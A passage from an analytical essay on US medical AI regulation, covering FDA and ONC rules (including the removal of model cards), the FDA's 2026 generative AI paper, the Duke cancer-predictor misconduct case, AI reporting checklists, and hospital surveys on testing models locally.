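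In its August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI devices, the FDA raises a milder form of the argument from delay, asking whether it should accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz (2026), a device regulation specialist, notes in the commentary *Regulating a Moving Target* that the FDA has suggested this exchange before but has been reluctant to make it.

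### The cost of weak evidence

The best reply is that selling a product without good evidence also does harm, and much of that harm goes unseen too. A hospital that buys a useless alarm pays for the software and for the time nurses spend answering it. Patients whose illness a tool misses will rarely learn that the tool was at fault, so lawsuits like those that threatened Merck are a weak deterrent here. Fraud law does not cover most of these cases either, as the cases of the four makers other than Theranos show.

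Whether proof before sale is worth the delay depends on a few quantities. A required test does more good than harm when:

(1 − *p*) × *H* × *L* > *p* × *B* × *T*

Here *p* is the share of products that work, *B* is the good that a working product does in a year, and *T* is the number of years the test delays it. *H* is the harm that a failed product does in a year, and *L* is the number of years before buyers notice and stop using it. If half of products work, and a failed product does as much harm in a year as a working one does good, the test is worthwhile whenever buyers would take longer to notice a failure than the test takes. Peltzman in effect found that *H* × *L* was small for drugs. The formula leaves out his main worry, which is that makers abandon some products because testing costs too much.

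For Epic's sepsis alarm, *L* was long. Many organisations were still using the first version four years after the Michigan study, though the Cleveland trial may have given some of them good reason to. *T* could have been short, because the Michigan study used records the hospital already had. Delay is therefore a strong argument against requiring a trial of patient outcomes for every product, but a weak one against requiring external validation.

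Weak evidence also harms makers whose products work. Buyers who cannot tell good products from bad may come to distrust them all, especially after a public failure. Coates cites research showing that fraud at one company lowers the share prices of innocent competitors. Peltzman recognised that if regulation provided an independent check that buyers trusted, demand for new drugs might rise by more than the check cost, and companies would introduce more of them. The number of new drugs fell instead, but doctors in 1962 were already buying new drugs readily, so hospitals that doubt medical AI might respond differently.

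### Expected effects on medical AI

If this view is right, requiring trials before sale would sharply reduce the number of new medical AI products without much increasing the share that work. Small makers would leave first, and the rest would concentrate on common conditions. Drug companies did the same after 1962, when the markets they entered with important new drugs were on average nearly twice as large as before.

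If this view is right, products that escape review, including much decision support software, should perform about as well in outside tests as products the FDA has cleared. Hospitals should drop bad products within a few years without a regulator telling them to. Governments should relax rules they adopted in a hurry once the costs become clear, and failures should not become more common afterwards.

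The view would be hard to defend if unreviewed products did much worse in outside tests, if hospitals kept buying products that had failed those tests, or if makers kept bringing out new products at the same rate after regulators demanded much stronger evidence. The many AI devices already on sale do not show whether makers would keep up that rate, because the 510(k) route rarely requires a trial.

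## Did regulators ask for more, and did it last?

Since 2014, American regulators have made rules on laboratory-developed tests, decision support software and what vendors must disclose about predictive tools in health records, and have undone some of them. This record is long enough to test three predictions. If scandals raise standards, regulators should have demanded stronger evidence after Theranos and after the Michigan study of Epic's sepsis alarm, and kept demanding it. If scandals mainly produce paperwork, most of the new demands should have been for descriptions, which a maker can write without running a new test. If scandals lead to hasty rules, officials should have withdrawn them once the costs became clear. A rule that follows a scandal may have had another cause, so the reasons officials gave matter as much as the dates.

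### Laboratory-developed tests

The FDA has long held that the 1976 device law covers tests that laboratories develop themselves, but for decades it chose not to enforce the law for them. Most of the early tests were simple, and hospital laboratories ran them for their own patients. By 2014 companies were selling complex genetic and cancer tests nationwide from a single laboratory. That October the FDA published a draft policy that sorted the tests by risk and would have phased in review over nine years, starting with the riskiest.

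Officials justified the draft by the growing complexity and reach of the tests. It cannot have been a response to Theranos, whose troubles became public a year later. In November 2015, a month after John Carreyrou's first article on Theranos, the FDA added individual failures to its argument by publishing twenty case studies of tests that had harmed patients or could have. These were not enough to get the policy adopted. In November 2016, weeks after Theranos closed its laboratories, the FDA shelved the draft and left the question to Congress and the incoming administration.

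Like the drug reformers of 1938 and 1962, reformers then had a bill ready to pass. The VALID Act would have put laboratories' tests and manufacturers' test kits under one system, with FDA review before sale for the riskiest. In June 2022 the Senate health committee attached it to a bill that renewed the FDA's funding, but Congress left it out of the final renewal in September and out of the year's spending law in December. Two juries had convicted Elizabeth Holmes and Ramesh Balwani that same year. University hospitals had lobbied against the bill because their laboratories devise many tests for rare conditions and would have had to pay for the reviews. Theranos was also an awkward example for the bill's supporters, because federal laboratory inspectors had shut the company's Newark laboratory without the FDA's help.

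With no new law, the FDA acted under the existing one. In May 2024 it finalised a rule that added ten words to its definition of a diagnostic product to expressly cover those made by laboratories. Laboratories would have had to meet the device requirements in five stages over four years, although the FDA planned to spare most tests already on sale from review. To justify the rule, it cited how much the tests had changed, published examples of inaccurate ones, and the pandemic, when many laboratories had sent it coronavirus tests with faulty designs or poor validation, and it used Theranos at most as an illustration.

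Laboratory trade groups sued, and on March 31, 2025, Judge Sean Jordan of the federal district court in eastern Texas struck the rule down. Its first stage was due to begin five weeks later, so no laboratory ever had to comply. He held that a device is a physical product, that a laboratory's test is a professional service, and that Congress had put laboratories under a separate law in 1988. He based the decision on what Congress had authorised, so a worse scandal would not have changed it. The government did not appeal, and the FDA restored the old wording in September 2025.

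Federal inspectors still visit laboratories, as they did Theranos, but they mainly check that a laboratory measures reliably. They do not assess whether a result tells the doctor anything useful about the patient. A laboratory can therefore sell a test that uses an AI model to read images of tumour tissue without first showing the FDA that the model's predictions are accurate for new patients.

### Decision support software

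Congress exempted much decision support software from device review in the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016, a law meant to speed up new treatments and technology. The exemption was not a response to a scandal. Its four conditions left much unclear, particularly what counts as a recommendation and when a clinician can independently review the basis for one. The FDA published draft interpretations in 2017 and 2019 and a final one in September 2022.

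The final guidance exempted less software than its makers had hoped. The FDA treated a program as a device if it gave a patient's risk score for a specific disease or offered one recommendation where a clinician might want a list of options. Software for urgent decisions, including stroke and sepsis alarms, was also a device. In February 2023 a coalition of software companies petitioned the agency to withdraw the guidance, arguing that it went beyond what Congress had allowed.

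The guidance came 15 months after the Michigan study and named the kind of product the study had tested. But the FDA based its argument on the wording of the law and the danger of automation bias, so a sepsis alarm would count as a device however accurate it was. The study may have made officials more willing to take a strict line, but the FDA's argument does not depend on it.

At least one maker of a sepsis tool, Prenosis of Chicago, has since taken its evidence to the FDA. In April 2024 it obtained De Novo authorisation for software that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis. Yet many organisations were still using the first version of Epic's alarm nearly three years after the FDA said that such alarms were devices. The FDA's guidance is not binding, and it does not remove products that hospitals already use routinely.

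In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its 2022 guidance. It no longer intends to enforce the device rules when software offers a single recommendation because only one makes clinical sense. It also excused many programs that estimate longer-term risk. The FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, presented the change as a way to remove needless regulation that hinders innovation, and did not base it on how well the software works. Software that raises urgent alarms still counts as a device. The part of the guidance closest to the Epic case therefore survived, but makers of longer-term risk scores have less reason than before to submit evidence to the FDA.

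### The duty to publish model cards

The rule that came closest to a general demand for information about hospital AI came from a different agency, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC). ONC is part of the federal health department and runs the programme that certifies health record software. Hospitals rely on certified records to take part in Medicare's data-sharing programmes. According to department figures in Healthcare Finance News' *HHS finalizes interoperability, algorithm transparency final rule*, more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians use certified software. A condition of certification therefore reaches almost every hospital, including its use of software that the FDA does not review.

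ONC used that reach in a rule known as HTI-1, which it proposed in April 2023 and finalised that December. From January 2025, a vendor whose records offered a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert or a readmission score, had to make 31 "source attributes" available to users. These were in effect a model card. As listed in Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), they covered:

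- who built the tool and who paid for it
- its intended use and patients, and its known risks and limits
- the data it learned from, how its developer validated it and how well it performed
- how the developer would maintain and monitor it

HTI-1 also required vendors to manage the risks of the tools they supplied. It set no minimum accuracy and required no new tests, so a vendor could comply while disclosing very little validation.

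#### Where the rule came from

When it finalised HTI-1, ONC cited President Biden's executive orders on racial equity and on safe AI. The AI order cannot have prompted the disclosures, because ONC had proposed them more than six months before Biden signed it, as the office noted in a later proposal (Federal Register, 2025). ONC had also required certified records to show the source or citation behind their decision support since 2012, before the public failures of medical AI.

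ONC reasoned that hospitals which could see how a model was built and tested would choose more accurate ones, and it used avoidable hospital admissions and sepsis as examples when estimating the rule's benefits. For sepsis, it estimated that more sensitive models could save up to $3 billion over ten years. Two years before the proposal, the Michigan researchers had shown how insensitive Epic's widely used sepsis model could be. The sepsis example is the clearest trace of the Epic case in any of these rules, but ONC used it to illustrate the benefits, not as its reason for acting.

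#### Why ONC withdrew it

In December 2025, less than a year after vendors began to deploy the cards, ONC proposed to end the disclosures and the risk-management duty. Vendors had told ONC that most clinicians lack the time or technical background to study source attributes while treating patients. ONC added that it had "no publicly available evidence indicating that a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had used a card. It also had no such evidence that the cards had led anyone to remove a poor algorithm or test one on local patients. It concluded that it had wrongly assumed hospitals would find the information valuable, and that the savings it had predicted were not appearing.

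Vendors also objected that other technology companies selling similar AI had no such duties, and ONC conceded that it lacked the power to treat them all alike. It said the requirements hindered innovation, and cited President Trump's January 2025 order telling agencies to review, and where appropriate rescind, actions they had taken under Biden's order on AI.

The complaint about unequal treatment has merit, because a hospital got a card for a tool from its records vendor but not necessarily for a rival tool from a start-up. That could equally be a reason to extend the requirement, although ONC could not have done so by itself.

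The evidence about use is thinner than the wording suggests. ONC's source for what clinicians do was an April 2025 letter from the EHR Association, the vendors' trade body, which wanted the duty removed and wrote less than four months after the cards first appeared. Even if people were reading the cards, one would expect little public evidence of it after one year, because hospitals do not usually publish the minutes of their purchasing committees, and the vendor or the hospital keeps any log of who opened a screen.

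Most of the public comments opposed the removal, according to Nonalgorithmic, an essay site on AI in medicine. Some commenters replied that the cards had never been mainly for clinicians on a night shift. They were for the hospital's governance, purchasing and safety teams, who decide whether to switch a tool on and can later compare what the vendor promised with what the tool did. ONC's remark about evidence covered administrators as well as doctors and nurses, so this reply does not fully answer it. Neither side has produced a count of how many people read the cards.

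The California Attorney General (2026) opposed removing the cards. The LTPAC HIT Collaborative (2026), which speaks for technology users in long-term care, asked ONC to keep them to support the governance and safety of algorithms. AMIA (2026), the American Medical Informatics Association, said the removals went beyond anything it had suggested. TechTarget reported that WEDI, a health data exchange association, also opposed changing the decision support requirements. The American College of Physicians asked for a risk-based transparency system if ONC could not keep the current one.

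#### What survived the comments

ONC released the final rule, known as HTI-5, on October 26, 2026. The rule's text, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (ONC, 2026), gives its aims as lighter burdens on developers, more competition and more innovation. The proposal would have removed 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria. The final rule cuts 14 and revises seven, according to *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026). *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) notes that ONC kept the criteria on privacy, security, usability and quality management. Even the EHR Association was glad that ONC had dropped some of its original proposals.

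ONC did not change its position on model cards. According to Nonalgorithmic, it acknowledged the value of transparency but held that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and for the federal rule against discrimination in health care. Both duties end on December 28, 2026, just under two years after the cards appeared. Hospitals that want the same information after that will have to require it in their contracts.

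ONC's own figures show how much turns on whether anyone read the cards. Pennic reports that HTI-5 will save $108.1 million a year, which ONC converts to a present value of $1.55 billion. The estimate of 2023 put the benefit for sepsis alone at up to $3 billion over ten years, or up to $300 million a year. The share of that benefit at which the cards would have matched the savings is:

$108.1 million ÷ $300 million = 36%

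The true break-even share is lower, because the $108.1 million covers all the changes in HTI-5 and the cards account for only part of it. The $300 million was an upper estimate, but it covered only one disease. By ONC's own figures, removing the cards was a mistake if hospitals used them even moderately well, though the cards produced none of the $300 million if nobody used them. As far as its published reasoning shows, ONC did not commission a survey or ask vendors for usage data before it decided.

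ONC could also have cut the cost without ending the disclosures. The 2023 rule required vendors to support predictive tools that used any item in a national list of standard patient data, including items such as the type of a patient's phone number. Vendors called this costly and of doubtful value. ONC's proposal also narrowed that list to the items such tools are likely to use.

The vendors' main argument raises a problem for the exemption Congress wrote in 2016, which depends on clinicians being able to review the basis for the software's advice. If clinicians lack the time and training to study how a tool works, that condition protects patients less than Congress assumed. Although a card describes a tool in general and the exemption concerns a particular recommendation, a clinician can hardly judge a risk score without knowing which patients the model was trained on.

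#### A case where the government counted

Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, has meanwhile been checking AI vendors more directly. In a pilot called WISeR, software helps decide in advance whether Medicare will pay for certain treatments in six states. Nonalgorithmic reports that the agency sent compliance demands to four of its six vendors in the first three months, according to records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained through a lawsuit. The complaints concerned late decisions, apparently inaccurate denials and an online portal that was not ready.

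In Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and clinicians' review of the rest raised the total to 84%, so clinicians approved 58% of the requests that the AI had not (22 of every 38). This is not an error rate, because the pilot always relied on people to review what the AI did not approve. Nobody could have worked out the 58% from a description of the software. The agency had the figures because it counted decisions, and they became public only through a lawsuit.

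### The FDA's 2026 discussion paper

In August 2026, between ONC's proposal and its final rule, the FDA published its ideas for devices built on generative AI. Rick Abramson, who runs the FDA's digital health centre, said the paper was meant to help useful innovation while protecting patients and keeping their trust. The FDA presented it as a response to the technology's unusual risks, and its announcement did not point to a past failure.

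The paper contains a two-part risk scale. One part grades what the software does, and Lenz lists four levels: informing without directing anyone, directing a person towards an action, acting under a clinician's supervision, and acting by itself. The other part grades how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. The law firm Covington (2026) explains that risk rises along both. A tool that drafts a leaflet on healthy eating would rank low, and one that adjusted a patient's insulin unsupervised would rank near the top. Note-writing software like that of Pieces Technologies is harder to place because it directs nobody, but a doctor who relied on an invented line about allergies could do grave harm. A graded scale suits such a product better than the 2016 exemption, under which software is either a device or not.

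For evidence before sale, the FDA suggests a "competency assessment" modelled on how doctors qualify. Doctors pass examinations, obtain a licence, practise under supervision and face reassessment later. The equivalent for software would have two parts:

1. Benchmarking, in which the maker runs the device on fixed sets of questions and cases to measure its clinical knowledge, analysis, safety and ability to cope with new material.
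2. Clinical confirmation, in which the maker tests the finished product closer to real use.

For confirmation, a maker might use real past cases, have clinicians judge the outputs, have actors play patients, run the software in silent mode, or do a prospective study.

Benchmarking alone would risk repeating Babylon Health's 2018 mistake of treating a score on examination questions as a sign that its software could do a doctor's job. Clinical confirmation covers much of what that test left out, because it uses symptoms described by real patients or imitated by actors. The suggested methods range from tests on old records to prospective use. A maker could satisfy the scheme as described without a randomised trial or any proof that patients fare better.

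Lenz finds the suggestions reasonable but thinks that the new vocabulary mostly renames the verification and validation that device makers already do. She also objects that the paper does not explain how a maker should set pass marks for a product whose answers vary from one run to the next, or how many cases a test needs. The number of cases matters because confirming an error rate as low as the one Pieces advertised would take about 300,000 outputs. If the FDA accepted a test of a few hundred, that test could rule out only error rates of about one in a hundred or higher.

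In *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the FDA envisages repeat benchmarks, checks by clinicians on samples of the output and monitoring for decline once a device is on sale. These measures matter more if the agency accepts greater uncertainty before sale. Lenz thinks some of them may need new legal powers, which is a serious obstacle after the ruling on laboratory tests. The FDA leaves open whether its existing authority is enough. It says the paper is not guidance, proposes no change of policy and sets no expectations for the evidence in future applications, so makers do not yet have to do anything differently.

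### Europe and Britain

European law offers a clearer case of a scandal that hastened a rule. In 2010 French inspectors found that the company Poly Implant Prothèse was filling breast implants with industrial silicone. The European Commission cited the affair when it proposed a new device law in 2012, although it had already begun work on a revision. Under that law, which has applied since May 2021, a notified body must examine much medical software that makers could previously certify themselves. The EU later gave makers of older devices until 2027 or 2028 to comply, and in December 2025 the Commission proposed to simplify the law. The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties on data quality, documentation, human oversight and accuracy for AI in devices that need a notified body. Makers originally had until August 2, 2027 to comply, but the Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in 2026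 both the European Parliament and the member states' governments backed August 2, 2028. Britain kept older rules, under which Babylon could register its symptom checker in the lowest risk class without outside review. In a letter that became public in 2021, the British regulator, the MHRA, told David Watkins that it shared his concerns about the app. It has since planned to move some such software into higher classes, and in June 2025 it tightened the monitoring of all devices after sale.

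### Causes and staying power

None of the American rules rests on a scandal as its stated reason. The closest connections are the sepsis example in ONC's estimate and the sepsis alarms in the FDA's 2022 guidance. A change of president fits the sequence better:

| Date | Step | Evidence or disclosure demanded | President | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2014 | Draft policy on laboratory tests | More | Obama | Shelved in 2016 |
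| December 2016 | Exemption for decision support software | Less | Obama | In force |
| September 2022 | Narrow reading of the exemption | More | Biden | Relaxed, except for urgent alarms and some others |
| December 2023 | Model cards | More | Biden | Ends on December 28, 2026 |
| May 2024 | Rule on laboratory tests | More | Biden | Struck down in 2025 |
| January 2026 | Wider reading of the exemption | Less | Trump | In force |
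| October 2026 | Removal of model cards | Less | Trump | Takes effect on December 28, 2026 |

All four steps towards more evidence came under Democratic presidents, and none has survived intact. Party does not explain everything, though. Obama signed the exemption into law, and the VALID Act had sponsors from both parties but failed in a Congress that Democrats controlled. A judge struck down the laboratory rule, although the Trump administration chose not to appeal. In April 2026 the FDA, under the same deregulating administration, refused to exempt radiology AI from 510(k) review.

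The FDA based that refusal on the 1976 device law. The reforms that followed sulfanilamide, thalidomide and the Dalkon Shield were acts of Congress, whereas the steps towards more evidence from 2014 to 2024 were agency rules and guidance, which a judge or the next administration can undo. So far the failures of medical technology have not moved Congress to demand more evidence, and the one relevant law it passed, in 2016, exempted software. Someone who believes that scandals lead to reform might have expected this while nobody had traced deaths to a particular AI product. That belief remains untested in medical AI by a disaster like the earlier three, but the failures so far give it little support.

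The sociologists who expect regulation to produce paperwork were right about the form of the main new duty, since HTI-1 asked for descriptions and no new tests. But they expect organisations to find such duties comfortable, so they would not have predicted that vendors would fight this one until its early removal by ONC. One explanation is that the cards carrying these descriptions cost too much for something few people read. Another is that vendors objected because hospitals can check the accuracy figures on a card, as the Michigan researchers checked Epic's. The first explanation supports HTI-5, and the second counts against it.

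Romano's criticism of hurried lawmaking does not apply to these rules, because the FDA spent ten years on its plan for laboratory tests and six on its interpretation of the exemption. ONC's decision resembles the correction that critics of costly rules hope for, but ONC made it before anyone had measured what the cards achieved.

Usage data could still settle the dispute over the cards. Vendors and hospitals may have nearly two years of logs showing who opened them, and hospitals know which tools they tested, rejected or switched off in that time. After December 28, some hospitals will demand the 31 attributes in their contracts and others will not. If the first group tests more tools on its own patients and drops more of the poor ones, the commenters were right about who read the cards. Answering the question of cause will take different evidence, chiefly the agencies' internal papers from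 2021 to 2023, which would show whether officials had the Michigan figures when they drafted the rules.

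## Do clinicians, hospitals and journals check claims more than before?

None of the American rules that demanded more evidence after 2014 has survived intact, so much of the checking falls to the people who publish, buy and use medical AI. At least one scandal has changed what they ask for. It concerned tests that researchers at Duke University built to predict from a patient's gene activity which cancer drug would work. Few people would have called the tests AI at the time, but they were models that learned patterns from data, and medical AI can fail in the same ways.

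### The Duke cancer predictors

Doctors often cannot tell in advance which patients a chemotherapy drug will help. In 2006 Anil Potti and his colleagues at Duke reported in *Nature Medicine* that they could predict this. They started with laboratory-grown cancer cells whose response to each drug was already known, and found the genes whose activity differed most between the most sensitive and the most resistant cells. They then built a model from those genes to predict how patients' tumours would respond. By August 2009, 212 papers had cited the work.

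Doctors at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston wanted to use the method and asked two of the centre's statisticians, Keith Baggerly and Kevin Coombes, to assess it. The pair could not reproduce the results from the published data and methods, so they worked backwards from the results to the steps that must have produced them. *Deriving chemosensitivity from cell lines* (Baggerly and Coombes, 2009) reported simple errors that poor documentation had hidden.

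Some of the gene lists had slipped by one row in the data table. For the drug cisplatin, the 45 entries on the published list did not separate sensitive cells from resistant ones. Once Baggerly and Coombes shifted the list by a row, 41 entries matched what the Duke software produced. The other four, which the software had not picked, were for DNA repair genes that the Duke team had cited as a biological reason to believe the test. The arrays that supplied the data could not measure two of them.

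For some drugs the team had also swapped the labels "sensitive" and "resistant". In its doxorubicin test, it counted 23 patients as sensitive and 99 as resistant, but the study it cited as the source had 94 sensitive and 28 resistant. A doctor who relied on a model with swapped labels would give the drug to the patients least likely to benefit. Only 84 of the 122 samples in the doxorubicin test were distinct, and some of the duplicates had opposite labels.

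The most impressive figure was an AUROC of 0.943 for predicting which breast cancer patients would respond to a combination that included cyclophosphamide. Baggerly and Coombes rebuilt the predictions and got 0.348, worse than guessing. They had to approximate some steps, so their figure is rough. But cyclophosphamide has no direct effect on cells in a dish because it works only after the body has processed it, so the cell data could not have shown which tumours were sensitive to it.

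#### How the trials stopped

Duke doctors used the tests to choose treatment for patients in three trials. The trials aimed to enrol 467 people with breast or lung cancer and had enrolled 127 by July 2010, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Evolution of Translational Omics* (2012), the report of an inquiry that the National Cancer Institute requested. The first public objection came in November 2007, when *Nature Medicine* printed a letter from the MD Anderson statisticians beside a rebuttal from Duke. Two other journals each rejected a letter about a related paper. Duke's leaders saw the affair as a dispute about obscure methods.

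Duke suspended the trials in October 2009, after Baggerly and Coombes's article and an enquiry from the National Cancer Institute. It then asked two outside statisticians to review the tests. During the review, Baggerly sent the university evidence that the Duke team had mislabelled all the samples in a new set of validation data. University leaders did not pass this evidence to the reviewers, for fear of biasing the review. The reviewers could not find a description of the methods detailed enough to replicate them, but still judged the approach "viable and likely to succeed", and Duke restarted the trials early in 2010.

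That July the newsletter The Cancer Letter reported that Potti had falsely claimed to be a Rhodes scholar, and more than 30 statisticians and bioinformatics scientists wrote to the National Cancer Institute's director about the tests. Duke suspended the trials again. The cancer institute had failed to reproduce the cisplatin results and asked for the original data. A Duke statistician then found that the data in one validation experiment differed from the source records. The test seemed to work on the altered data but not on the true data. Duke ended the trials between November 2010 and February 2011.

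In the Department of Health and Human Services' *Findings of Research Misconduct* (2015), federal investigators concluded that Potti had reversed the responses of 24 of 133 patients in one dataset and switched the labels of 46 of 89 samples in another. He had also written in a grant application that 6 of 33 patients responded to a drug, when only 4 had enrolled and none had responded. Journals retracted nine papers. Potti neither admitted nor denied the findings, and no court made them, so the department's term, "research misconduct", fits better than "fraud".

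Several bodies could have caught the errors earlier. The committee that reviewed the trials' scientific merit apparently trusted the papers because journals had accepted them. In 2009 the FDA wrote to the researchers that the tests needed its permission for use in trials, but Duke's ethics board decided they didn't after hearing nothing further. The FDA has no record of receiving the researchers' reply. Two outsiders who had access to much of the data eventually found the errors through patient work.

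### Lock the model, then validate it

The Institute of Medicine asked researchers to lock a model before validating it, which means writing down every step of the calculation, including the threshold, and making no further changes. It asked them to confirm the locked model on samples not used to build it, ideally without knowing the patients' outcomes. It also asked them to publish the data and code, state exactly what the test is for, and not change the test during a trial without a formal amendment. The Duke team had used different thresholds for breast and ovarian tumours in studies it described as validation, so it cannot have been testing one locked model.

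A short calculation shows why locking matters. Suppose a useless model has a 5% chance of passing a test by luck, and its developers try 20 versions on the same samples. If the versions are independent, the chance that at least one passes is:

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

Real versions resemble one another, which lowers the figure, but the best-looking one still owes part of its score to luck.

The report led to a list of 30 criteria for deciding whether a test of this kind is ready to guide treatment in a trial, which scientists at the National Cancer Institute and elsewhere published in 2013 (McShane and colleagues, *Criteria for the use of omics-based predictors in clinical trials*). The scandal is more directly linked to these criteria than to any of the FDA or ONC rules, because the institute commissioned the inquiry in response to the case. But the criteria applied to cancer research that the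 institute funds or reviews, so a company selling decision support software to hospitals did not have to meet them.

### Reporting checklists for AI

The Institute of Medicine also wanted journals to rethink their safeguards. Publishing the data does not guarantee that others can reproduce the results. Baggerly and Coombes cite a survey of 18 papers in *Nature Genetics*, published when the journal already required authors to deposit raw data. For ten of them, outsiders could not have reproduced the results even in principle.

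Medical journals had used checklists since the 1990s to make authors report how they ran a study. International groups of researchers and editors have since written versions for AI:

| Checklist | Year | Type of study | What authors must report about the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| CONSORT-AI | 2020 | Randomised trials | Version used, how staff selected and entered data, skills users needed, how the output fed into decisions, analysis of errors |
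| DECIDE-AI | 2022 | Early, small-scale use in clinics | How clinicians used the advice and how often they agreed with it, errors and harms, changes to the software during the study |
| TRIPOD+AI | 2024 | Building or validating a prediction model | Sources of data, number of patients, missing data, fairness between groups, access to code and data |
| STARD-AI | 2025 | Diagnostic accuracy | How the team collected, labelled and divided the data, how it tested the model, possible bias |

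The checklists cover only what authors report, so a team can comply with TRIPOD+AI by stating that it never tested its model at another hospital. That disclosure still helps, because readers can then give the claim less weight.

Studies of adherence to the CONSORT-AI reporting guidelines disagree, mostly because they measure it differently. *Randomized Clinical Trials of Machine Learning Interventions in Health Care* (Plana, Shung and colleagues, 2022) examined 41 trials and found that none met every item and 38 did not analyse the software's errors. *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions with the CONSORT-AI reporting guidelines* (Martindale, Llewellyn and colleagues, 2024) examined 65 trials and found that the median trial met 90% of the items. These results do not show that reporting improved between 2022 and 2024, because a trial that meets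 90% of the items fails the first measure but scores well on the second.

The checklist may not explain the 90% either. Only 10 of the 65 trials mentioned using it, and only 3 of the 52 journals that published them endorsed or required it. Reporting was also weakest on some of the items that matter most for checking a claim, such as the version of the algorithm and access to the software or its code.

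Trials are reported better than other studies in the field. In *Completeness of reporting of clinical prediction models developed using supervised machine learning*, Andaur Navarro, Damen and colleagues (2022) scored 152 studies against the original 2015 TRIPOD checklist. The median study met 39% of the items that applied to it. Those studies predate TRIPOD+AI, which is too recent for a fair test of its effect.

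The timing gives little support to the idea that product failures led to reporting checklists such as CONSORT-AI, which appeared nine months before the Michigan study of Epic's sepsis alarm. That study prompted an editorial on the importance of external validation, *The Epic Sepsis Model Falls Short* (Habib, Lin and Grant, 2021), but nobody is required to follow an editorial.

### What hospitals test

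The best evidence on hospitals comes from the American Hospital Association's yearly information technology survey. Questions about predictive models were added only in 2023, according to *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems*. No comparable national figures exist for the years before the Michigan study, so the survey cannot show whether that study led hospitals to test models more.

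Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues (2025), in *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals*, analysed the 2023 answers. They found that 65% of hospitals used predictive models, and that 79% of those used models from the company that supplied their records software. Among the users, 61% had tested models for accuracy on their own health system's data and 44% had tested them for bias in the same way. As shares of all hospitals, those figures work out as follows:

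| Of every 100 US hospitals in 2023 | Accuracy | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| Used models and reported a local test | 40 | 29 |
| Used models and reported no local test | 25 | 36 |
| Did not use models | 35 | 35 |

About a quarter of American hospitals therefore relied on predictions that they had not reported checking for accuracy on their own patients. The figure for bias is more worrying, because a model can look accurate overall while failing one group. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied an algorithm that hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. It used predicted costs as a stand-in for illness, and it ranked Black patients too low because the health system spent less on them than on equally ill white patients. Black patients made up 17.7% of those it selected automatically, but would have made up 46.5% if the ranking had reflected illness.

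Hospitals were more likely to test locally if they built their own models, had high operating margins or belonged to a larger health system. Those that do not test are therefore disproportionately independent hospitals that have little money, buy finished models and employ few specialists who could examine them. Their patients may also differ most from those of the big academic centres that publish validation studies.

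ONC's *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI* (2025) compared the survey's answers for 2023 and 2024 and found that the share of hospitals using predictive AI rose from 66% to 71%. (Its estimate for 2023 is a point above that of Nong and colleagues.) In 2024, 82% of the hospitals using it said they had evaluated models for accuracy, 74% for bias, and 79% after putting them into use. The 82% can't be compared directly with the earlier 61%, which covers only tests on a health system's own data. ONC did not set that condition, so a hospital that had studied the vendor's figures might have counted itself among the 82%.

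Hospitals report these answers themselves, usually through a chief information officer who may also be responsible for the testing. About half of hospitals responded in 2024, according to *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*. Researchers weight the answers to match the country's hospitals on traits such as size and location, but they cannot correct for the possibility that hospitals that take AI seriously are more likely to respond.

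Published research is less encouraging. Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 22 studies in *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* and concluded that hospitals make too little use of continuous monitoring, often skip subgroup bias tests, and differ widely in their capacity to oversee AI. The review is small and mixes very different kinds of study, so it doesn't provide a rate to compare with the 79%. Both findings could be right if many hospitals check a model only once after installing it.

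Hospitals are also moving towards products that are harder to test. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* draws on the 2025 survey, which 2,351 hospitals answered. A hospital can test a sepsis alarm by running it on old records and counting how often it was right. A tool that drafts notes doesn't give one answer to compare with the record, so somebody has to read its notes. No single hospital could read enough of them to confirm an error rate as low as the one Pieces Technologies advertised.

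### The Joint Commission's guidance

The Joint Commission accredits most American hospitals, and Medicare accepts its accreditation in place of a routine government inspection. In September 2025 the Joint Commission issued guidance on AI with the Coalition for Health AI, a non-profit group whose members include health systems and technology companies. The guidance, *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*, has seven parts: governance, patient privacy and transparency, data security, ongoing quality checks, confidential safety incident reporting, risk and bias assessment, and staff training.

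A hospital could satisfy several of these with documents alone, but meeting the part on quality takes more. Under that part, hospitals should find out from the vendor how it tested the tool and whether the test patients resembled their own. They should also keep monitoring the tool in use, most closely where it affects clinical decisions. The Michigan study showed that hospitals needed something close to this.

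However, a hospital can ignore the guidance without losing accreditation. The Joint Commission announced a voluntary certification as well, but the hospitals most likely to seek it already test their AI tools. The guidance also depends on vendors answering questions. Once ONC's model cards end, a large health system can require the answers in its contract, but a small rural hospital may have to accept whatever information the vendor offers.

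### Who should answer for mistakes

Clinicians' groups have pressed harder for better evidence. In June 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest organisation of American doctors, adopted policies that call for transparency, audits and physician oversight of AI in care and coverage decisions (Physicians Practice, *AMA adopts new policies to keep AI under physician oversight*, 2026). Responding to a pilot in Utah that lets software prescribe autonomously, the AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, wrote that doctors must be able to trust that systems "have been rigorously evaluated before they are integrated into patient care" (Henry, *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts*).

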